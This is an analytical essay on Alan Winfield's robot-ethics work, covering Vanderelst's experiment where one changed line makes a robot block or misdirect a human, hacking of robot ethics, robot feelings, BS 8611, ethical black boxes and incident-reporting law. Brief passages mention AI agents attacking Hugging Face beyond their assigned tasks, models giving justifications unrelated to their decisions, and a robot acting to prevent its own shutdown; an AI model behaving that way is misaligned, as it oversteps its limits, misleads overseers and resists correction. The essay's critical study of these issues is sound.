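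Moor supported building explicit ethical agents but saw a problem with Asimov's first law. A robot assistant that followed the law might interfere with many of its owner's plans, because most plans involve some risk. He also pointed out that a person might prefer to choose their next meal even if a robot were competent to do it. Winfield's experiment did not raise this problem, because nobody in it wanted to go near the hole.

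### One changed line of code

Vanderelst then used the same kind of machinery to produce a robot that harms people. Two NAO robots played a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. One robot stood in for a human and had to choose between two places on the floor without knowing which one won. The other was an assistant that knew the answer. About once a second, the assistant considered five options: do nothing, go to either place, or point to either place. It predicted the player's choice from the direction the player was moving, and assumed the player would go wherever it pointed.

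The assistant scored each predicted outcome by how far the player, or the assistant itself, would end up from the wrong place. If *d* is that distance in metres, the score is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10 × (d − 0.25)))

Someone standing at the wrong place scores about 0.08, and someone a metre away from it scores more than 0.99. The ethical assistant considered only the player's score and chose the option that made it highest. When the player headed for the wrong place, the assistant waved its arms and pointed to the right one.

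Vanderelst then changed one line so that the assistant used its own score instead of the player's. It went to the winning place itself, and blocked the player if the player was also heading there. In another version, he put a minus sign in front of the player's score. Since −0.08 is higher than −0.99, the assistant directed the player to the wrong place, although it gained nothing from this.

The results did not change Winfield's mind at first. *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) still advocated ethical robots, with laws to prevent misuse. The published version (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018) reports the same three experiments but ends with "serious doubts" about putting ethical decision making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. Winfield confirmed in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018) that two years earlier he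 had thought the benefits outweighed the risks.

The later version adds a discussion of who might corrupt a robot's ethics. A dishonest manufacturer could secretly add behaviour that exploits its customers, much as Volkswagen cheated on diesel emissions. A user or engineer could choose bad settings, though manufacturers could prevent this by making the ethics impossible to adjust. Most seriously, hackers could reverse the ethics of a whole fleet of driverless cars. Winfield thinks ethical robots are "uniquely vulnerable" to hacking because a few rules control so much of their behaviour.

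Encryption would help, as would having a robot check its rules with a secure server, but Winfield doubted that either would stop a determined attacker. In 2016 the plan was for a robot that failed the server check to shut down. By 2018 the plan was to let it keep running without explicit ethics, which suggests that he had come to see this as a safe fallback.

I find the hacking argument the strongest of these, but it proves less than Winfield thinks. The Volkswagen comparison gives it little support, since the company cheated without any ethical machinery. The dangerous part of Vanderelst's robot was its ability to predict what a person would do, which a driverless car needs anyway to avoid hitting people. Winfield himself argued in *Robots with Internal Models* (2014) that robots may not be able to be safe without simulating themselves and their surroundings. If he was right, leaving out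 the ethical rule makes a robot less convenient to turn against people, but the robot still has most of what an attacker needs. Making a robot ethical adds the most danger when the robot would otherwise know little about people, as with a care robot that has to learn what its owner fears or wants.

Winfield's objection is narrower than the title of his 2025 talk suggests. He still wants every robot to be an implicit ethical agent, designed to make harm less likely, and he thinks people are responsible for what robots do. Moor thought aiming only for implicit agents was "to be content with too little".

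### Do language models count?

Winfield said in 2025 that no real-world ethical robots existed, and that none probably would for some years. Yet by then companies were training widely used language models on written principles. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude using a document it calls a constitution.

Moor would probably have treated these models as serious candidates. He counted software as well as hardware as robots, and he thought that training a neural network might give a machine ethical insight. He also proposed testing a machine by asking it to justify its decisions. Language models can discuss a wide range of moral problems and give reasons for their answers, which Winfield's robot could not do. In Wallach's terms, they combine both approaches, since people write the principles and the model learns how to apply them from examples and feedback.

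But a good justification does not guarantee good behaviour. OpenAI's agents could tell that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assigned tasks, but they did it anyway. A model may also give a persuasive reason that had little to do with how it reached its decision. Moor's test would work better if it compared what a machine says with what it does when nobody asks it for a justification.

Winfield's claim was defensible if he meant physical robots in everyday use. The 2026 tests in which language models operated robots show how quickly that could change, but the tests measured whether the robots could do the jobs, not whether they behaved ethically. His view of machine ethics as the work of a few scholars was already too narrow in 2025, because it left out companies trying to give their products values.

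Academic researchers have started to connect the two kinds of work. Yamakawa, Slavkovik and colleagues (2026) organised a workshop in Singapore that they believe was the first international one to bring together "emergent" machine ethics and formal methods, which use logic to specify and check a system's behaviour. Michael Fisher, who had changed Winfield's mind in 2013, was among the organisers. The FEAR workshop's *Welcome to FEAR 2026* (2026), for a meeting in Manchester that November, still lists how to specify, implement and validate ethical reasoning as research topics.

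Language models also change the argument about corruption. They lack the small set of rules that Winfield thought so vulnerable, and no single line of code in them turns good values into bad ones, so Vanderelst's minus sign has no exact equivalent. But the general worry remains, because anyone with a copy of a model can retrain it, and its broad knowledge of people would be useful for harming them as well as helping them.

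### Could a robot have feelings?

Winfield changed his mind about robot feelings too. When he first wrote about them on the blog in 2007, he held that engineers can easily make a robot behave as if it has feelings, but that really having them is quite different. In 2011 he compared such robots to actors, who are pretending. He worried that people would think a robot liked or cared for them. *Robot ethics and bad workmen* reports that he considered it unethical to build a robot that gives the impression of having feelings, and gives Paro, a furry robot seal used for therapy, as a well-meant example.

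By June 2014 he was no longer sure of the distinction. In *Your robot doggie could really be pleased to see you*, Winfield (2014) argued that people wrongly treat feelings as messy body chemistry and thinking as clean and computer-like. They also assume that only living things can feel, but struggle to say which ones. They judge whether a dog has feelings largely by its behaviour. Aircraft imitate birds but really fly, he added, and a robot might likewise behave as if it had feelings and really have them.

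Winfield thought that giving a robot feelings would take more than programming it to wag its tail. The key was a simulation of itself, which the robot could use to predict how its own and others' actions would affect it. Such a robot might show something like regret about being switched off. If it could also simulate other robots and people, it might have empathy. Eventually, he thought, its decisions would show feelings so authentically that nobody could argue they were not real.

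A colleague objected on Twitter that Winfield was confusing feelings with emotions, and that his design might produce artificial empathy but not artificial emotion. Winfield published the objection under the post and partly conceded it. He wrote that he had used "feelings" in the everyday sense, that he was not sure he understood emotions well enough to argue, and that he was really exploring "artificial subjectivity".

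That reply brings back the problem he was trying to avoid. Anyone can see whether a machine is flying, but a feeling, in the everyday sense, also involves experience. A robot could predict that being switched off will stop it from reaching its goal, and act to prevent it, without minding. Three months later Winfield discussed the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that there is "something that it is like to be" a conscious creature. The June argument doesn't show why a self-model would produce that.

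Winfield's ethical robot already had a simple simulation of itself and of those around it, yet in 2015 he called it a zombie. This is consistent with his view, since he had only said that a robot with feelings could exist eventually, but he would need to explain what a richer model adds. His older worry about deception also becomes harder to dismiss if convincing behaviour is the test, because the robots most likely to pass include those that companies design to seem fond of their customers.

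## Present harms, and the case for standards and accident investigation

Winfield wants engineers and lawmakers to deal with robots that deceive their users, among other present-day harms. In a public debate in October 2014, he said he had once been convinced that brilliant inventions would improve society just by being brilliant. He now thought that "ethics need teeth", meaning that principles have to lead to standards, and standards to legislation. He has helped write principles and standards, and has lobbied for compulsory accident reporting.

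### Principles for roboticists

The principles came out of a meeting that two British research councils held in September 2010. Winfield (2011), in *Revisiting Asimov*, presented them as an update of Asimov's laws, addressed to roboticists instead of robots:

- Robots are tools with many uses. Nobody should design them solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except in the interests of national security.
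- People, not robots, are responsible agents. As far as is practicable, they should design and operate robots to comply with the law and with fundamental rights, including privacy.
- Robots are products, and their designers should make them safe and secure.
- Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not use deception to exploit vulnerable users, and should make a robot's machine nature transparent.
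- Every robot should have an identifiable person who is legally responsible for it.

The first commenter objected that "national security" can mean anything. Winfield replied that he liked this part least. The group had added the exception so that roboticists who work on military robots would not reject all five principles. The compromise is understandable, but it lifts the ban on lethal robots for the people most likely to build them.

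Two months earlier, in *Robot ethics and bad workmen*, an editorial for the journal Industrial Robot, Clive Loughlin had called Winfield's ideas for ethical roboticists laudable but "perhaps a tad optimistic". He compared them to a visa form that had asked him whether he had ever committed an act of terrorism, since very few people can ever have answered yes, and people who obey a code of ethics are not the ones to worry about. Winfield's later demand that principles be backed by law is the best answer to this objection, because a law can bind people who would ignore a principle. Principles can also help a well-meaning manufacturer who hasn't thought of a particular harm.

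Loughlin's harder case was Paro, a robot seal whose makers say it reduces patients' stress. In his comments on the principles, Winfield accepted that some users want the greatest possible illusion. He was more concerned about unscrupulous manufacturers exploiting children or people with cognitive impairments. By that reasoning, Paro is acceptable as long as nobody exploits the patients who use it. But under the same principle, a robot's machine nature should be transparent, and Paro works by hiding it.

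### The robot teddy bear

The draft British guide that Winfield announced at the 2014 debate listed 15 ethical hazards under four headings: societal, use, legal and financial, and environmental. The published version, BS 8611 (2016), lists 20. Designers who follow this voluntary guidance treat ethical harms the way safety engineers treat physical ones, by listing the hazards, judging the risks and changing the design to reduce them.

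Winfield and Winkle (2020), in *RoboTed*, tried the method on an imaginary robot teddy bear. RoboTed recognises its owner's face, responds to hugs, tells stories and talks using a chatbot on the internet. Parents can also watch and listen through it. These are some of the hazards they found:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| The child plays with it obsessively | Medium | Add a "RoboTed needs to sleep now" function |
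| The child believes it has feelings | Medium | Stop the chatbot using language that suggests feelings |
| Parents rely on it to mind the child | High | Remove the child-minding function |
| Nobody can find out what caused an accident | High | Build in a secure data recorder |

The exercise is useful because it led them to drop a feature that a company would probably have advertised. It also shows how easily one remedy can undo another. A bear that says it needs to sleep encourages the child to think of it as alive, which is the deception the next change is meant to prevent. The bear could instead say "RoboTed needs to recharge", which would limit playtime just as well and would be true.

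The grades in the RoboTed tables are also crude because they reflect only likelihood, whereas BS 8611 defines ethical risk by both the frequency and the severity of exposure to a hazard. Tripping over the bear gets the same grade, medium, as its battery overheating, which could start a fire. Winfield and Winkle acknowledge that the process is subjective and that there are no agreed measures for hazards such as over-trusting. They recommend involving psychologists and a wide range of users.

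### Should robots have a gender?

In *Robots should not be gendered*, Winfield (2016) extended the principle about deception to everyone, since everyone reacts to gender cues. He argued that a robot cannot have a gender in any meaningful sense, so a designer who gives it one is deceiving people. He also opposed building humanlike robots before their intelligence matches their appearance, because people expect a robot that looks human to behave like one. He worried most that sexualised robots would worsen the objectification of real women and girls.

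Andra Keay, who runs the trade association Silicon Valley Robotics, shared these concerns but thought Winfield had missed half the problem. In Robohub's *Should robots be gendered?* (2020), she argued that people usually assume a neutral-looking robot is male. The makers of Pepper, a childlike humanoid, describe it as gender neutral, but Keay has found that Americans tend to see it as a female helper and people in Asia tend to see it as a boy.

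A reader had made nearly the same objection in 2016, and Winfield answered that several manufacturers already give their robots genderless voices. That answer is about what designers intend, while Keay's point is about what people perceive. Her evidence about Pepper is only her own impression, though it would be easy to test. If she is right, the worry about sexism remains, but the deception argument is much weaker, because a designer who has tried to avoid gender cues isn't deceiving anyone.

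Keay's preferred example is Relay, a hotel delivery robot that beeps instead of talking. Its makers found that people expected a talking robot to answer questions and be more competent. A robot that beeps therefore also avoids the mismatch between appearance and ability that bothers Winfield.

### The ethical black box

RoboTed's data recorder is an example of what Winfield calls an ethical black box, which logs a robot's sensor data, internal state and decisions. Around 2017, he and Marina Jirotka of Oxford proposed that every robot should have one.

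Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*, expect accidents to be much more common with social robots, which work among people, than with factory robots in safety cages. Social robots have untrained and sometimes vulnerable users, move around untidy homes, and can do psychological as well as physical harm. The forecast is sensible, but there is hardly any data to test it. The researchers knew only from national press reports that a shopping-mall security robot had bruised a child's leg.

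The IEEE transparency standard that Winfield's group drafted grades how well different people can find out what a system did and why. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft, which sets separate levels, up to 5, for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. For investigators, level 2 requires a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, commands and movements. Level 3 adds the robot's main decisions, level 4 the reasons for them, and level 5 tools for displaying the log. According to AI Standards Hub's *IEEE 7001-2021* (2022), the finished standard came out in March 2022 and is free to read.

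The draft's minimum is very low. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for any one group, and level 1 for users requires a manual explaining how the robot will behave. The drafters accept that simply calling a product "compliant" would be misleading, and want companies to report the level reached for each group.

Level 3 for investigators also requires the log to follow an existing standard, and robots in general had none. In May 2022 Winfield published a first draft of one and invited comments. He gave four reasons for it:

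- Investigators would find accidents and near misses easier to investigate.
- Designers and operators could use the data to fix and improve their robots.
- A robot could use its log to answer a user who asks, "Why did you just do that?"
- Developers could share recorders and adapt them to different robots, which might encourage manufacturers to sell them.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) contains the draft. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. According to a footnote, however, a robot that consults its own log to explain itself breaks this one-way rule. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

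A record can include motor commands and actual positions, touch and infra-red readings, camera images, sound, and a code for each decision with the reason for it. But the draft makes all these fields optional, presumably because robots have different parts. A manufacturer could fill in every required field by logging little more than the time and a checksum, and an investigator would learn almost nothing from the log. A later draft could fix this by requiring each robot to log its decisions and the data from whatever sensors and motors it has.

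### Two staged accidents

RoboTIPS, a research project that began in March 2019, tested the recorder by staging accidents. In the first scenario, a neighbour finds an elderly woman called Rose collapsed on the floor at home. Her robot fetches drinks, reminds her to take her medicine and should call for help if she stops moving, but it has called nobody and is wandering aimlessly.

The pandemic delayed the first trial until April 2022, when the team staged it in the Bristol laboratory's model flat with a Pepper robot. The five volunteers were all men, so Rose became Ross. Only the man playing Ross knew the whole plot. The others played the neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the housing manager. Two investigators from Oxford, Lars Kunze and Keri Grieman, knew nothing about what had happened. They examined the robot and the kitchen, read the log and interviewed all five witnesses, who were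 not always reliable.

Winfield reports that Kunze and Grieman correctly worked out the robot's part in the accident and recommended several operational changes. He left their findings out of his account because he wanted to repeat the exercise with new volunteers.

A staged accident has a great advantage over a real one because the organisers know the right answer. In the trial, two outsiders found it from a log and witnesses, but no second pair worked from the witnesses alone, so the trial could not show how much the log helped. Adding such a pair would take little extra effort and would test Winfield's claim that investigation without a recorder is "difficult, if not impossible".

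In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024), Winfield, Webb and colleagues give a much fuller account of a trial that February. An exoskeleton is a powered frame that a person wears, here to lift boxes in a warehouse. In the story, a worker called Paul scuffles with his supervisor, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul ignores advice to take a break and carries on without waiting for a replacement supervisor. A box then falls on his face and knocks him out.

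The recorder saved twelve values every second, but because of a fault that day, it captured nothing from the sensors on Paul's muscles. The investigators therefore couldn't establish whether he had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, but the investigators had low confidence in this evidence. A quick shove might also fall between two readings.

They were much more confident about the second accident. Every value in the log dropped to zero when Paul fell, so they concluded, correctly, that the exoskeleton had lost power. The organisers had disconnected it. The paper calls the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence", but later says they could equally mean the recorder had failed. It recommends adding a regular "heartbeat" signal to show that the robot is working. Without one, the investigators' high confidence was not fully justified.

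The investigators also found the data hard to understand, and wanted a tool to plot it or play it back. They wished they had read the log before interviewing the witnesses, but recognised that a log can mislead because it records only part of what happened. One practical recommendation was a fail-safe to stop the exoskeleton freezing under load when the power fails. But Carl Macrae, who led the team, is an authority on accident investigation and helped write the 2020 framework, so the trial doesn't show how well less expert investigators would do.

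### Energy, water and work

In his June 2025 talk, Winfield denied that AI is an existential threat, then discussed the energy, water and labour it uses. Several of his figures are wrong or misleading.

He compared the Go champion Lee Sedol with AlphaGo, the program that beat him in 2016. Lee burned about 170 kilocalories in a two-hour match, which Winfield converted to 1 watt. The correct figure is about 100:

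170 kcal × 4,184 joules = 711,280 joules

711,280 joules ÷ 7,200 seconds ≈ 99 watts

AlphaGo reportedly used 50,000 watts, about 500 times as much power as Lee, not 50,000 times.

Winfield also said that optimising the biggest language model in a 2019 study produced five times the lifetime emissions of a car, and that the energy cost between one and three million dollars. The study, *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* by Emma Strubell and colleagues, gives that emissions figure for an unusually expensive automated search for a model design, not for ordinary training. The dollar figure is its estimate for renting the computers, and electricity is only part of that cost.

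He cited an estimate that training "ChatGPT-3" took 700,000 litres of water and that each user interaction takes about half a litre. Both numbers originate in a study of GPT-3, *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Pengfei Li and colleagues, 2023). The study estimated that the model uses half a litre for roughly 10 to 50 medium-length answers, or 10 to 50 millilitres each. Winfield's figure is about right for a long conversation, but 10 to 50 times too high for a single question.

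He repeated the researcher Kate Crawford's prediction that training generative AI will soon use more energy than a country such as Japan. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) made a more modest projection, that all the world's data centres together would use slightly more electricity in 2030 than Japan did when the report was published. Training is only part of what data centres do, and electricity is only part of a country's energy use. Winfield is right that AI's demand for energy is large and growing, but these corrections matter because he was asking his audience whether they could justify using AI at all.

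Winfield said that people fear AI will destroy jobs but "the opposite is happening". He described people who label speech and images to train AI, but gave no figures for jobs lost. Companies have blamed AI for layoffs, so it may be both creating and destroying jobs. Announced layoffs don't show which effect is larger, because companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted anyway, and a count of layoffs leaves out people who were never hired. A laid-off graphic designer is also unlikely to take a job labelling images for driverless cars.

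Winfield makes a better point about the quality of the new jobs. Content moderators watch violence and abuse for a typical salary of $28,800 a year, and some develop symptoms resembling post-traumatic stress. This harm would be serious even if AI created far more jobs than it destroyed.

### What the law requires

In the same talk, Winfield recommended a public database of AI incidents, but warned that it relies on cases that reached the media and probably includes only a small fraction of incidents. He had already lobbied for mandatory incident reporting at a conference on safe and ethical AI in Paris in February 2025. He was pleased that the conference's ten-point call to action included mandatory reporting, but disappointed that it did not mention energy.

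Opponents worry that companies' reports will be used against them in court. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes one of them, the policy analyst Adam Thierer, who prefers a narrower focus on critical incidents. A representative of the Future Society, a policy group, replies that learning from reported incidents would give a company evidence that it had acted responsibly.

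In aviation, as Winfield and colleagues explain, information from major accident investigations may be used only to improve safety, not to punish people or support legal claims. Yet Winfield also promotes the black box as a way to establish accountability, and the IEEE standard sets levels of transparency for lawyers. He needs to say who may use a robot's log, because witnesses and manufacturers will be less open if the log can be used against them in court.

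The European Union's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to keep automatic logs, and their providers to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. But *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Even then, the duties will cover a social robot only if it has a listed use, such as recognising emotions, or if its AI is a safety component in certain regulated products, so a simple companion robot may not be covered.

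Other European rules come closer to what Winfield wants. Since December 2024, manufacturers of consumer products, including robots, have had to notify the authorities when a product causes death or serious harm to someone's health. The new Machinery Regulation, due to apply from January 2027, requires some autonomous machines to record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for a year. But it excludes many household appliances, so it might not cover a robot like Rose's.

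The United States has no general federal duty to report AI incidents. Makers of consumer products, including home robots, must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning of a defect that could create a substantial hazard. Car companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful AI models to report critical safety incidents, but that law applies to the models, not to robots. None of these rules requires home robots to carry a recorder.

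The OECD's *Common reporting framework of AI Incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, but countries are free to ignore them. The lack of a recorder also weakens existing reporting duties. If Rose lived in the EU, the manufacturer would have to report a serious accident that its robot had caused, but without a log it might be impossible to tell whether the robot had caused her fall or merely failed to call for help.
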